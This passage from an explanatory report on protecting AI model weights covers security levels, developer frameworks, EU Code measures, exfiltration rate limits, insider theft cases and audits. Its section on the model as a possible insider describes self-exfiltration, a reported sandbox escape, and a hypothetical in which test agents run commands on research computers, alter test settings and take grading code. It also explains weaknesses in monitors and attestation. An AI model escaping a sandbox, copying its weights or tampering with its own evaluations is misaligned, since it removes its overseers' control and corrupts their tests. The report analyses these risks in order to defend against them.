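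RAND builds on general security standards. Its SL3 benchmark includes the NIST requirements that apply to many defence contractors, and its SL4 benchmark includes the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services. A developer that does not meet one of these standards has probably not reached the corresponding level, but meeting the standard is not enough to show that it has.

### The draft standard for SL5

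*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn a RAND level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and was published in May. It specifies the details that NIST's catalogue leaves open, for a developer facing OC5 attackers. For example, it applies the two-person rule to operations on the weights of protected models and the encryption keys that guard them.

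The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, especially buildings, chips and vetted staff. Its main requirements are:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single facility, where only tested and signed code may run
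- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave
- buildings based on the US rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals
- five tiers of staff vetting, with at least two authorised people present in the most sensitive areas

The draft has a broader scope than RAND's 2024 study. It covers tampering and loss of service as well as theft, and it extends to research secrets and the models' inputs and outputs.

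Version 0.1 is also incomplete. Future versions will add most of the ordinary high-security controls and map the standard to the Pentagon's requirements for classified cloud systems. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to models that try to steal their own weights or sabotage research, though future versions probably will. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a strong state. If nobody can, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

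Current hardware also falls short. An SL5 chip must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Thiergart and colleagues note that part of this protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and that commercial suppliers do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask the manufacturers now.

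#### The cost to research

Critics of high security levels argue that they slow research, and some of the draft's requirements would do so. Engineers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would have to be tested and signed first. Nobody could use a wireless device in the secure areas. The experts in RAND's study disagreed most about measures of this kind, both on how much they would help and on how much they would cost.

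The draft limits the damage by letting researchers run experiments with less thoroughly checked code elsewhere on the isolated network, as long as the code never touches protected weights directly. That should suit people who only need a model's answers, but it helps less with training or with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Much interpretability work aims to make models safer, so a developer that adopts SL5 should provide good tools for doing it inside the enclave.

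Selling access is a bigger problem because a network with no outside connection cannot answer customers' requests. The draft covers only development, training and internal use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running finished models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and links that physically carry data in only one direction. The design requires limited connectivity and fixed software. A government department might accept those limits, but a company that updates its product every week probably could not.

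### What the largest developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link stronger security to more dangerous capabilities, but they set different thresholds. They also revise their frameworks often, so an auditor needs the version that was in force on the date under review.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required its ASL-3 standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy set no equivalent threshold for cyberattacks. ASL-3 aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights, but not states that specifically target the company. A revision that took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those with standing access to the systems that process the weights,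 from the threats ASL-3 aimed to stop.

That exclusion matters because RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an OC3 insider. A developer that excludes such people has not reached SL3, however well it defends against outsiders. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed and which requires every Security Goal to cover insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It also dropped its promise to stop training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy is a weaker commitment to weight security, although the company's actual protections may have improved.

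OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. It says a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier models High. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required security controls for High models, such as access management and several layers of defence, but did not specify a RAND level or any excluded attackers. It required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until the company had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. An auditor reviewing Astra should therefore ask for that specification and check which attackers it names.

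In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models that give strong help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. It also warned that one developer's security does much less good if others do not match it. The recommendation for cyber models is too low for the EU Code, because SL2 does not cover threats from insiders. Google has signed the Code, so its Security Goal has to go further.

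### Whether AI makes weak attackers strong

RAND's experts scored the attackers in 2024, when AI was little help to a skilled hacker. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results that cast doubt on those scores. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

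Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run cost $168. At that price, an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget would pay for five runs, and an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 59.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A frontier developer should have staff watching for intruders around the clock. Stealing weights would also require moving more than a terabyte of data out of the building unnoticed, which is a different task from breaking in.

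A weak attacker also needs a model without safeguards. Open-weight models are the obvious source. In 2025 they trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by six to ten months. AISI found a narrower gap in later tests, but cautioned that those tests could not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. The other source is theft, since a criminal who stole Astra's weights could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack another developer.

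Real attacks so far look more ordinary. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Several companies' models also reached outside systems during tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

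Tests on real products also show a limit to models' hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, describes tests in which the model attacked real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the "elite" category. And a model cannot give a hobbyist a state's wiretaps, legal cover or long-cultivated informants, which account for much of the difference between OC4 and the classes below it.

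AI therefore seems to be bringing some OC3 hacking methods within reach of OC1 and OC2 attackers, without giving them the full capabilities of an intelligence service. The classes need not change, because they measure money, people and access, but AI changes how much an attacker can do with a given budget. Under RAND's method, once an OC2 attacker can feasibly find unknown flaws, the defences against such flaws belong in the SL2 benchmark. A developer that adopted the 2024 list for SL2 and never updated it may no longer be at SL2.

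This is a good reason to treat SL3 as the minimum for any frontier model, even one that no state would try to steal. SL3's insider measures also help against outsiders who take over an employee's account, and AI makes such takeovers easier.

### A Security Goal for a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer called Cedar has signed the EU Code and is about to train a model that it expects to be able to break into well-defended company networks. Cedar will sell access to the model through an interface. It currently protects its weights to SL3.

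Cedar should aim for SL4. Its Security Goal could read: "Our protections should stop criminal groups, insiders with access to the weights, and standard operations by state intelligence services. They may not stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states." The Code always requires protection against the first two groups. The goal adds states because Cedar has good reason to expect attacks from them. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful to almost any intelligence service, especially those that lack enough skilled hackers.

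This comparison with the alternatives uses invented figures. As in the earlier example, a theft would cost the firm $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. Each total is the yearly cost of security plus the average yearly loss from theft.

| Goal | Yearly cost of security | Yearly chance of theft | Total for Cedar | Total for society, including Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $100 million | 5% | $200 million | $700 million |
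| SL4 | $250 million | 2% | $290 million | $490 million |
| SL5 | $1.25 billion | 1% | $1.27 billion | $1.37 billion |

Left to itself, Cedar would stay at SL3. Society does best with SL4.

Cedar's finance director could defend SL3 by arguing that a theft would do less harm because strong states already have excellent hackers and an open-weight model may offer similar help within a year. But moving to SL4 is still worth the cost if a theft would do more than $5 billion of harm in total, and a thief with a few months of unrestricted use could do that much by attacking hospitals or power companies. Cedar can lower the goal later if open-weight models catch up.

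SL5 would offer better protection, but Cedar could not reach it in time, and an isolated network would end the online service that pays for the security. On these figures, SL5 is a better choice than SL4 only if a theft would cause more than $100 billion of harm. Theft of a model that could automate AI research might cause that much, and Thiergart and colleagues give such automation as a primary reason for SL5. If Cedar expects to train such a model in 2029, it should start planning the building now.

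The probabilities are unknown, and a developer could easily pick numbers that justify the level it already has. An auditor should check how much the assumptions would have to change to alter the answer. For example, if SL4 cut the chance of theft only from 5% to 4%, it would save society $120 million a year on average but cost an extra $150 million, so SL3 would be the better choice.

Cedar is still at SL3, so it also has to consider timing. If the SL4 measures will not be ready when the model acquires the dangerous capability, Cedar can delay the later part of the training run or keep the strongest checkpoints on one small system that already meets SL4. In its California framework, Cedar should commit to SL3 now and give a date for SL4. Claiming SL4 before reaching it could violate the state's ban on misleading statements.

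### Research secrets outside the weight-security duties

Even if a developer protects its weights perfectly, the knowledge of how to make them could still leak or be stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to clean training data and a cheaper way to run a finished model.

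In July 2026, after consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale for weights to cover secret insights. They kept the attacker classes and expanded the list of attack methods to 44, including six that matter mainly for insights, such as getting a researcher to talk or looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to the corresponding levels for weights.

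Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and scattered. A researcher can explain a valuable idea over dinner. The experts considered human sources the greatest threat, and they rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees. The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. This becomes burdensome at the higher levels of protection, where a company may have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations.

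A thief can use stolen weights immediately by running the model. Using a stolen insight takes chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of insights could therefore use 10^26 operations to train a model that would otherwise have taken almost 3 × 10^26.

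The duty in the three state laws covers only weights, so it does not cover training methods. EU law is less clear, because Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms but Article 55 does not. The EU duty probably covers source code on the training servers but not an idea in a researcher's head.

Trade secret law lets a company sue someone who steals its methods, but it does not oblige the company to protect them for the public's sake. There is a case for letting companies decide how well to protect their insights, since many are harmless and open publication has driven much of the field's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should keep secret, and they accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. Cedar could lawfully make that choice in all three states. It should still check whether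 its research documents describe the defences around the weights, because those descriptions would help a thief steal the weights too.

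## Putting the protections in place

Once a developer has decided which attackers to stop, it needs specific measures against them. Appendix 4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the most detailed list attached to any of these laws, pairing each objective with a measure for achieving it. For example, to account for every copy of the weights, a signatory keeps a secure registry of the devices and places that store them.

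The appendix's list is a minimum. A signatory must do whatever its Security Goal requires, so a developer such as Cedar, which aims to stop ordinary state operations, needs more than the list contains. For example, RAND expects two people to approve sensitive actions from SL3 upwards, but the appendix does not include this. A developer bound only by the state laws can ignore the appendix, but it must follow any item it copies into its published framework.

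### Ordinary network security

An attacker who wants the weights may start with an easier target, such as an employee's laptop. Appendix 4.1 therefore covers the whole company network. It lists multifactor login, strong passwords, limits on sharing accounts and devices, and a separate network for guests. It also lists 802.1X, a standard that requires devices to identify themselves before joining the network, and a "zero trust" design, in which every system checks every request, even those from inside the building.

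These measures prevent someone from using a stolen password or a visitor's computer to reach the weights directly. Staff have to log in more often and are occasionally locked out. These measures do not stop an attacker who takes over a session after an employee has logged in, because the attacker then has the employee's access. Signs of a takeover include one account being used from two cities at once, or an engineer's account opening storage that the engineer never uses.

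The appendix adds email filters against phishing, regular software updates, and policies on removable media such as USB drives. The removable media policy is the weakest of these, because a written rule does not stop anyone from plugging in a drive that can hold the whole model. Cedar should switch off USB storage on every computer that can read the weights. Updates close known flaws, but installing them can mean restarting machines during a training run, so engineers may want to postpone them. The security team can find outdated servers by comparing its list of machines with the update records, but it will miss any server that is not on the list.

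### Finding every copy

The registry helps the developer keep track of copies that might otherwise be forgotten, such as a checkpoint that a researcher saved for a test a year ago on a poorly protected server. It slows work only slightly, but engineers can no longer make a quick copy without recording it. Nobody can maintain the registry by hand across thousands of servers, so the storage software should add and remove entries. The registry also has to record deletions, because the Code's security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

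A registry misses any copy of the weights made without the approved tools. The team can find these copies by scanning for very large files with no registry entry, or by comparing the registry with storage totals. If the registry lists 40 copies of a 1-terabyte model but the company's disks hold 43 terabytes of weights, three terabytes are unaccounted for. Few people should be able to read the registry, because it would show a thief where the copies are stored.

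The registry is also a good place to record a hash of each weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. Each server can then detect tampering by checking the file against the recorded hash before loading it, which takes about eight minutes for 1 terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second. The Code's list does not include this protection. The appendix does tell signatories to check training data for signs of tampering, but that would not catch an intruder who edits the finished weights. California's law covers unauthorised modification and Illinois's covers tampering, so developers there need a check of this kind. The check fails if the intruder can also replace the recorded hash, so different staff should control the file and the record.

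The Code also requires access controls on every device that stores weights, and an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company does not administer. The alert should catch an employee with a portable drive or an intruder sending the file to a rented server. But a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move 1 terabyte in about 2.2 hours, so an alert sent at 2 a.m. is of little use if nobody reads it until 9.

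Cedar should therefore block such copies by default and let named staff approve exceptions. Its engineers will sometimes have to wait, for example when they move a model to a new data centre whose machines are not yet approved. If the system produces many false alarms, staff may start to dismiss alerts unread, which will be evident from the record of how quickly they closed each one.

### Encrypting stored weights

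The Code requires developers to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security. A stolen drive or an intercepted transfer is then useless without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take more than 10^50 years, so a thief will look for the key rather than try to guess it.

The Code therefore has signatories keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can refuse to release a key unless the computer has started with approved software. An intruder then cannot simply copy the key from an ordinary file.

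Encryption slows access to the weights only slightly, because current processors have circuits built for it. At 4 gigabytes per second, a server decrypts 1 terabyte in about four minutes. The bigger drawback is the risk of losing the key, since a developer who loses the key also loses the model. A careful developer keeps a backup key and splits it among several people so that none of them can use it alone.

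Encryption most often fails through legitimate access. An intruder who takes over an account with permission to read the weights gets them already decrypted. An engineer may also leave a key in a configuration file, and researchers have used cheap equipment to read keys off the wiring between a TPM and the main processor. The log of key requests may show how a thief decrypted the weights, which the stolen file will not. The security team should investigate any request from an unfamiliar computer or at a time when no server was starting.

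In the Code, "256-bit security" refers to the work an attacker must do, not the length of the key, which makes the requirement stricter than it looks. Many web connections encrypt data with a 256-bit key but establish that key using a method that offers only about 128 bits of security. The practical risk is slight, because no attacker can break 128-bit security by guessing either. Such a connection still falls short of the Code's wording, and an auditor who sees only the encryption setting would miss the shortfall.

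### Protecting weights in use

Chips calculate with decrypted weights, so the developer has to decrypt them somewhere. The Code allows this only for legitimate use and only in non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A thief who gets hold of a discarded or badly protected disk should then find no readable weights on it. Restarts take longer because each server has to fetch and decrypt the weights again.

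Unencrypted weights usually end up on disk by accident. When memory fills up, an operating system may move part of it to disk. When a program crashes, it may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study. Staff can check for exposed weights by searching the disks for a known sequence of numbers from the model.

Weights in ordinary memory are still readable to anyone who controls the server's operating system, including a cloud company's administrator. In confidential computing, the processor sets up a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the administrator cannot read it. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program in the sealed area, a step called attestation. A separate key server checks the statement against a list of approved programs and withholds the decryption key if the program is not on the list.

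Protecting model weights while chips are using them usually slows the work only slightly when a chip works on data it already holds. The slowdown is larger when data keeps moving between chips, because the hardware has to encrypt each transfer. Engineers also lose many debugging tools, because those tools work by reading memory that is now protected.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe, so a bug in approved software can still leak the weights. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, university researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. A thief with such a key could make an unsafe machine look like an approved one. Warning signs would include the same machine's identity appearing in two places, or a key request from a machine missing from the registry.

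The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Cedar might reasonably leave it out of a training cluster in its own guarded building if the hardware cannot support it across thousands of chips. Leaving it out would be harder to justify on rented servers that another company's staff administer. "As appropriate" does not qualify the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights during use, so Cedar must still meet that objective in both places.

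### Limiting how fast data can leave

Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. The developer must have a security team review these interfaces for flaws, or use automated reviews as strict as those for its other sensitive code. The developer must also harden the interfaces against exfiltration. The Code gives output rate limiting as an example but does not set a rate.

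An output limit works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each make 1 terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. At 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second:

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The same copy takes about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. A thief who can run a program where the weights are stored might first convert them to half a byte per parameter, which halves the time and usually reduces the model's ability only slightly.

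| Total rate out of the system | 1 terabyte | Half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 58 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 6 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 125 megabytes per second (a one-gigabit line) | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |

The calculation assumes that the limit applies to all data leaving the system combined. If Cedar limits each connection to 1 megabyte per second and the thief opens ten, copying the file takes 28 hours. A thief who controls several servers can also take a different part of the file from each. The limit therefore has to cover the combined traffic of all servers and accounts, including connections staff use for backups and maintenance.

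A delay also helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Suppose Cedar's staff have a 20% chance of noticing on any given day. The chance that they notice is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%, over 12 days, but only about 23% over 28 hours. The 93% is optimistic because it is calculated as if each day brought an independent chance of detection. If Cedar's monitoring does not cover the channel that the thief is using, more time will not help it detect the theft.

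The limit on outgoing data is harder to set for a popular service. One token is about four bytes of English text, so a server that produces 10,000 tokens per second sends out about 40 kilobytes per second. A hundred such servers need 4 megabytes per second for legitimate traffic. A thief who used a tenth of that allowance could copy 1 terabyte in 29 days. Lowering the limit would slow customers' answers, and raising it would let the thief copy data faster.

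Developers can check for stolen weights by comparing the data their servers send out with billing records. If customers paid for a billion tokens in a day, the servers should have sent about 4 gigabytes of text, plus some formatting. If they sent 90 gigabytes, the excess is about what a thief copying weights at 1 megabyte per second would take in a day. The check is much less precise for models that also produce images or video, because those files are far larger and vary more in size.

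Cedar's engineers will still need to move whole checkpoints between sites, which is impossible at these rates, so they will need a separate, faster route. That route will be the obvious target for attackers. Cedar should keep it closed except during scheduled transfers and compare the amount of data sent with the size of the intended file.

### Access lists and buildings

Signatories must explicitly authorise every person and program that can reach the weights, enforce this with multifactor login, and review these authorisations at least every six months. The review removes access that people keep after they change jobs. If an engineer moves to another team the day after a review and nobody removes their access, it can last another six months, long enough to copy 1 terabyte at 100 kilobytes per second. Developers should therefore remove access on the day of the move and use the review to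 catch mistakes.

The review takes managers' time, and it fails when they approve every name without looking. Suppose Cedar reviews 300 accounts and removes none, although the logs show that 80 of them have not been used to access the weights since the last review. An auditor should doubt that anyone checked. The review also needs to cover programs, because a forgotten automated process can keep running with its permissions for years.

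The Code also restricts physical access. Only people who need to enter a data centre or other sensitive workplace may do so, and the developer must regularly inspect these places for unauthorised people and devices. This makes it harder to remove a drive or attach equipment to a server. Repairs take longer when a visiting technician needs an escort. Badge systems fail when one employee holds the door for another, but the developer can detect this if someone uses a computer in a room their badge never opened. A developer that rents its servers does not control the building, so it needs a contract that gives it the entry records and the right to inspect.

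### Employees and contractors

Many of these controls do little against a person whose job requires access to the weights. Appendix 4.3 therefore tells signatories to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. Suppose each such person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing their account to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such event in a year is about 63% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.999^1000) and about 5% with 50.

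This restriction slows research, because the other 950 people need an interface that lets them answer their questions without seeing the weights. If that interface is poor, they will ask for exceptions. A growing list of exceptions is an early sign that the restriction is failing.

Appendix 4.4 adds background checks and training. The checks cover employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights. They also cover people who could get into the systems that manage that access, so an administrator who never opens a weight file still needs a check. Checks delay hiring, and data protection and employment law limit what a company may ask. A check can reveal a false identity or past fraud, but it can't predict what someone will do years later.

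The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who joined the company in 2019, shows this limit. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account while in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

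The judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding received a prison sentence one day short of 12 months, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

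Google had security guards, cameras at most building entrances and badge readers, according to the Justice Department's indictment, but these do not stop an employee from misusing a work laptop. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the allegation that Ding copied data from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop. An alert triggered only by the original files leaving the company would miss this. The uploads may not have looked unusual either, because they went to Google's own cloud service.

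The stolen pages described Google's chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer. The prosecutors' account does not mention weights, and a terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a note-taking app. The case is therefore better evidence of how research secrets leak than of how weights do. It is still relevant to weights because Ding's uploads went on for about a year. In that time, a thief copying 100 kilobytes per second could take about 3 terabytes.

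The other recent case has yet to reach trial. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer was not authorized to enter the room, but cameras showed the engineer near it half a dozen times in September. The complaint also describes repeated searches for meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

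A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and the trial should begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said in October that it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

Even if prosecutors prove their case, it will not be one of weight theft. But a recording of executives' conversations could reveal how a company protects its weights or who can approve a copy, so inspections for hidden devices should include meeting rooms as well as server halls. Staff training should cover whom to tell about a strange device, such as one found behind a television, and the people who receive these reports need to be able to compare them with door-camera footage and search records. Training takes a few hours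 a year. A developer should be concerned if it has trained thousands of people and never receives a report.

### The model as a possible insider

Appendix 4.4 also treats models as potential insiders, citing the risks of sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. A model cannot read its own weight file just by running. It produces text, and other software turns some of that text into commands. The Code's main measure is to run that software in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own restricted resources), so that the commands can reach only what the task requires.

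Models can escape a sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 before they reached Hugging Face. They may also reach the developer's own machines. Suppose Cedar is testing several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One agent finds a way to run commands on Cedar's research computers, and the others use the same method to change the test's settings and retrieve the private grading code. Stolen grading code is much less dangerous than stolen weights, but an agent that can run commands on a research computer may be able to reach anything that computer can access, possibly including weights.

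Developers should block access from sandboxes to their own internal machines as well as to the internet. Each agent should also have its own account, because an agent using an engineer's account has all of the engineer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two acted. These limits make agents less useful, since an agent that cannot reach the research cluster cannot fix a problem there. Warning signs include commands run on a machine where the agent had no task and changes to settings that no employee requested. When several agents build on one another's work, each step may look harmless on its own, so the security team has to read the agents' logs together.

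The state laws' phrase "internal or external parties" may not cover a model that copies itself when nobody intended it to, but a person will often be involved. If an outsider plants instructions that cause an agent to send the weights away, the outsider has made the transfer, using the model as a tool. If an employee deliberately gives an agent the means to send them, the employee is an internal party.

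SB 53 supports both sides of this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, as well as certain conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be theft if a human did it. The legislature therefore knew that models might act this way, and a regulator could argue that it would not have left such an obvious threat out of the weight-security clause. A developer would answer that the legislature named models in the definition but chose "parties" in the weight-security clause.

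The developer's reading of that clause is probably the better one, but the developer gains little from it, because a framework must still manage catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If a model might copy itself with catastrophic results, its developer has to address that danger somewhere in the framework.

### Replacing a listed measure

A signatory may replace a measure listed in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective. The Code's examples of reasons for doing so are the company's organisation and existing technology. In its report to the AI Office, the signatory must explain why the replacement achieves that objective. Saving money may be the reason for a change, but it does not show that the replacement meets the objective.

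Cedar could reasonably stop using TPMs and keep its keys in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in transit and in storage. If the module releases a key only to an approved machine and records every request, it protects the keys at least as well as a TPM in each server. Cedar would have to show the AI Office that administrators cannot extract the keys and that the connection between the module and the servers is secure.

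By contrast, Cedar could not replace its copying alerts with a monthly review of the logs. The objective is to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, and a thief with a fast connection needs only a few hours to copy the weights. The review might identify the thief weeks later, but the weights would already be gone. Having every employee sign a confidentiality agreement would not help either, since a thief is already willing to break the rules.

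The wording of each objective affects how much freedom a signatory has. Some objectives call for the "prevention" of an event, such as unauthorised copying, while others call only for a "reduction" of a risk, such as exfiltration through an interface. No measure, including those the Code lists, prevents every attack, so the AI Office should ask whether a replacement stops at least the same attacks as the listed measure. A replacement can pass that test even if it works quite differently, and Samwald and colleagues expressly welcome alternatives that are equally secure and more efficient.

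A substitution that satisfies the Code can still breach a state framework. If Cedar's California framework promises to keep keys on TPMs, Cedar breaks that promise when it moves them to another device, even if the new device is safer. Cedar should revise the framework before making the change and publish the new version with its reasons within the 30 days that SB 53 allows. It could also promise from the start to keep keys in dedicated hardware from which no employee can copy them. An auditor can still check that promise, and Cedar would be free to change the device.

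## Verifying that the protections exist and work

Staff may ignore a good security plan, and the weights may be stolen even if they follow it. An auditor therefore has to establish whether the developer has a written plan, whether staff follow it, and whether it would stop the attackers named in it. Reading the plan shows only that it exists. The auditor can use logs and spot checks to find out whether staff follow it. To judge whether it would stop a particular attacker, somebody has to try to break in or know a good deal about how such attackers work.

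The Illinois audit will be the strongest check on whether staff follow the plan. Only the EU Code makes a developer explain why its protections would stop the attacker.

| Law | Main check | Is there a written practice? | Does the developer follow it? | Would it stop the named attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Report to the AI Office, with outside tests "as appropriate" | Yes | Mostly on the developer's word | The developer must argue that it would |
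| Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | Only if the framework promises it |
| California | Published framework, whistleblowers, investigations | Yes | Only after a tip or an investigation | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Published framework, investigations, a new rule-making office | Yes | Only after a tip or an investigation | No |

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a Model Report for each model they put on the market. Its security part must state the Security Goal, describe every protection in place, and explain how the protections meet the goal and how far they match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study. The final Code dropped SL3 as a minimum, but the AI Office can still ask Cedar, which aims for SL4, to go through RAND's list for that level and explain why any item is missing.

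The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day the model launches, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may take another 15 business days if it sends an interim report, which does not have to describe the security measures. The AI Office therefore might not see the details of how a developer protects its weights until three weeks after launch, when the weights are already months old. It should have the developer's general safety and security framework about a week before launch, but that document describes the protections only at a high level.

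For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. That exception should not excuse a company that cut its security team but did not change the model. A separate rule requires an update whenever the developer has reason to think its case for the model's safety is materially weaker, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of risk.

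Signatories must also review their framework at least once a year and record each time they failed to follow it and why. An auditor should ask for this review early, because it lists the lapses the developer's own staff have already found. If a company with thousands of employees lists none, the auditor should question whether the review was thorough.

### Outside reviews and break-in tests

All of this is still the developer's own account. Appendix 4.5 of the Code adds ways to test it, and three of its seven measures apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks":

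- regular security reviews by an independent outside party
- frequent red-teaming, in which people try to break in on the company's behalf
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws in the company's public-facing systems

The other four have no such qualifier. They are periodic integrity tests of staff, a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws, intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and a security team that responds to the alerts.

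Integrity testing is the least familiar of these, and the Code doesn't define it. A company might have someone pose as a recruiter, offer an engineer money for a file and see whether the engineer reports the offer. The result shows only how that engineer behaved on that day. Staff who discover the test may also trust the security team less, which matters when the team depends on them to report strange requests.

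The Code calls for outside reviews only if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate. The developer judges its own expertise, and a team that doesn't know what it is missing will tend to overrate itself. Cedar should not assume that its expertise is adequate. It aims to stop state intelligence services, and its expertise is inadequate for that unless it has hired people who know how those services work.

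A signatory that replaces outside security reviews with another measure must explain in its Model Report how that measure achieves the same objective. The Code does not expressly require an explanation from a signatory that skips the reviews because it considers its own expertise adequate, although a signatory that uses no outside evaluator for capability tests must always justify the omission. A signatory that has an outside security review must pass on any available report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could sign a contract that keeps a critical review from the AI Office, so the AI Office should ask whether a review took place and who wanted the confidentiality clause.

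However, "as appropriate" doesn't mean optional. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which could include the kind of test that EU financial law requires. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the most important financial firms to have hired attackers imitate real criminals or spies against their live systems at least every three years. It would be odd not to require a similar test of a developer whose model can break into banks.

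### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

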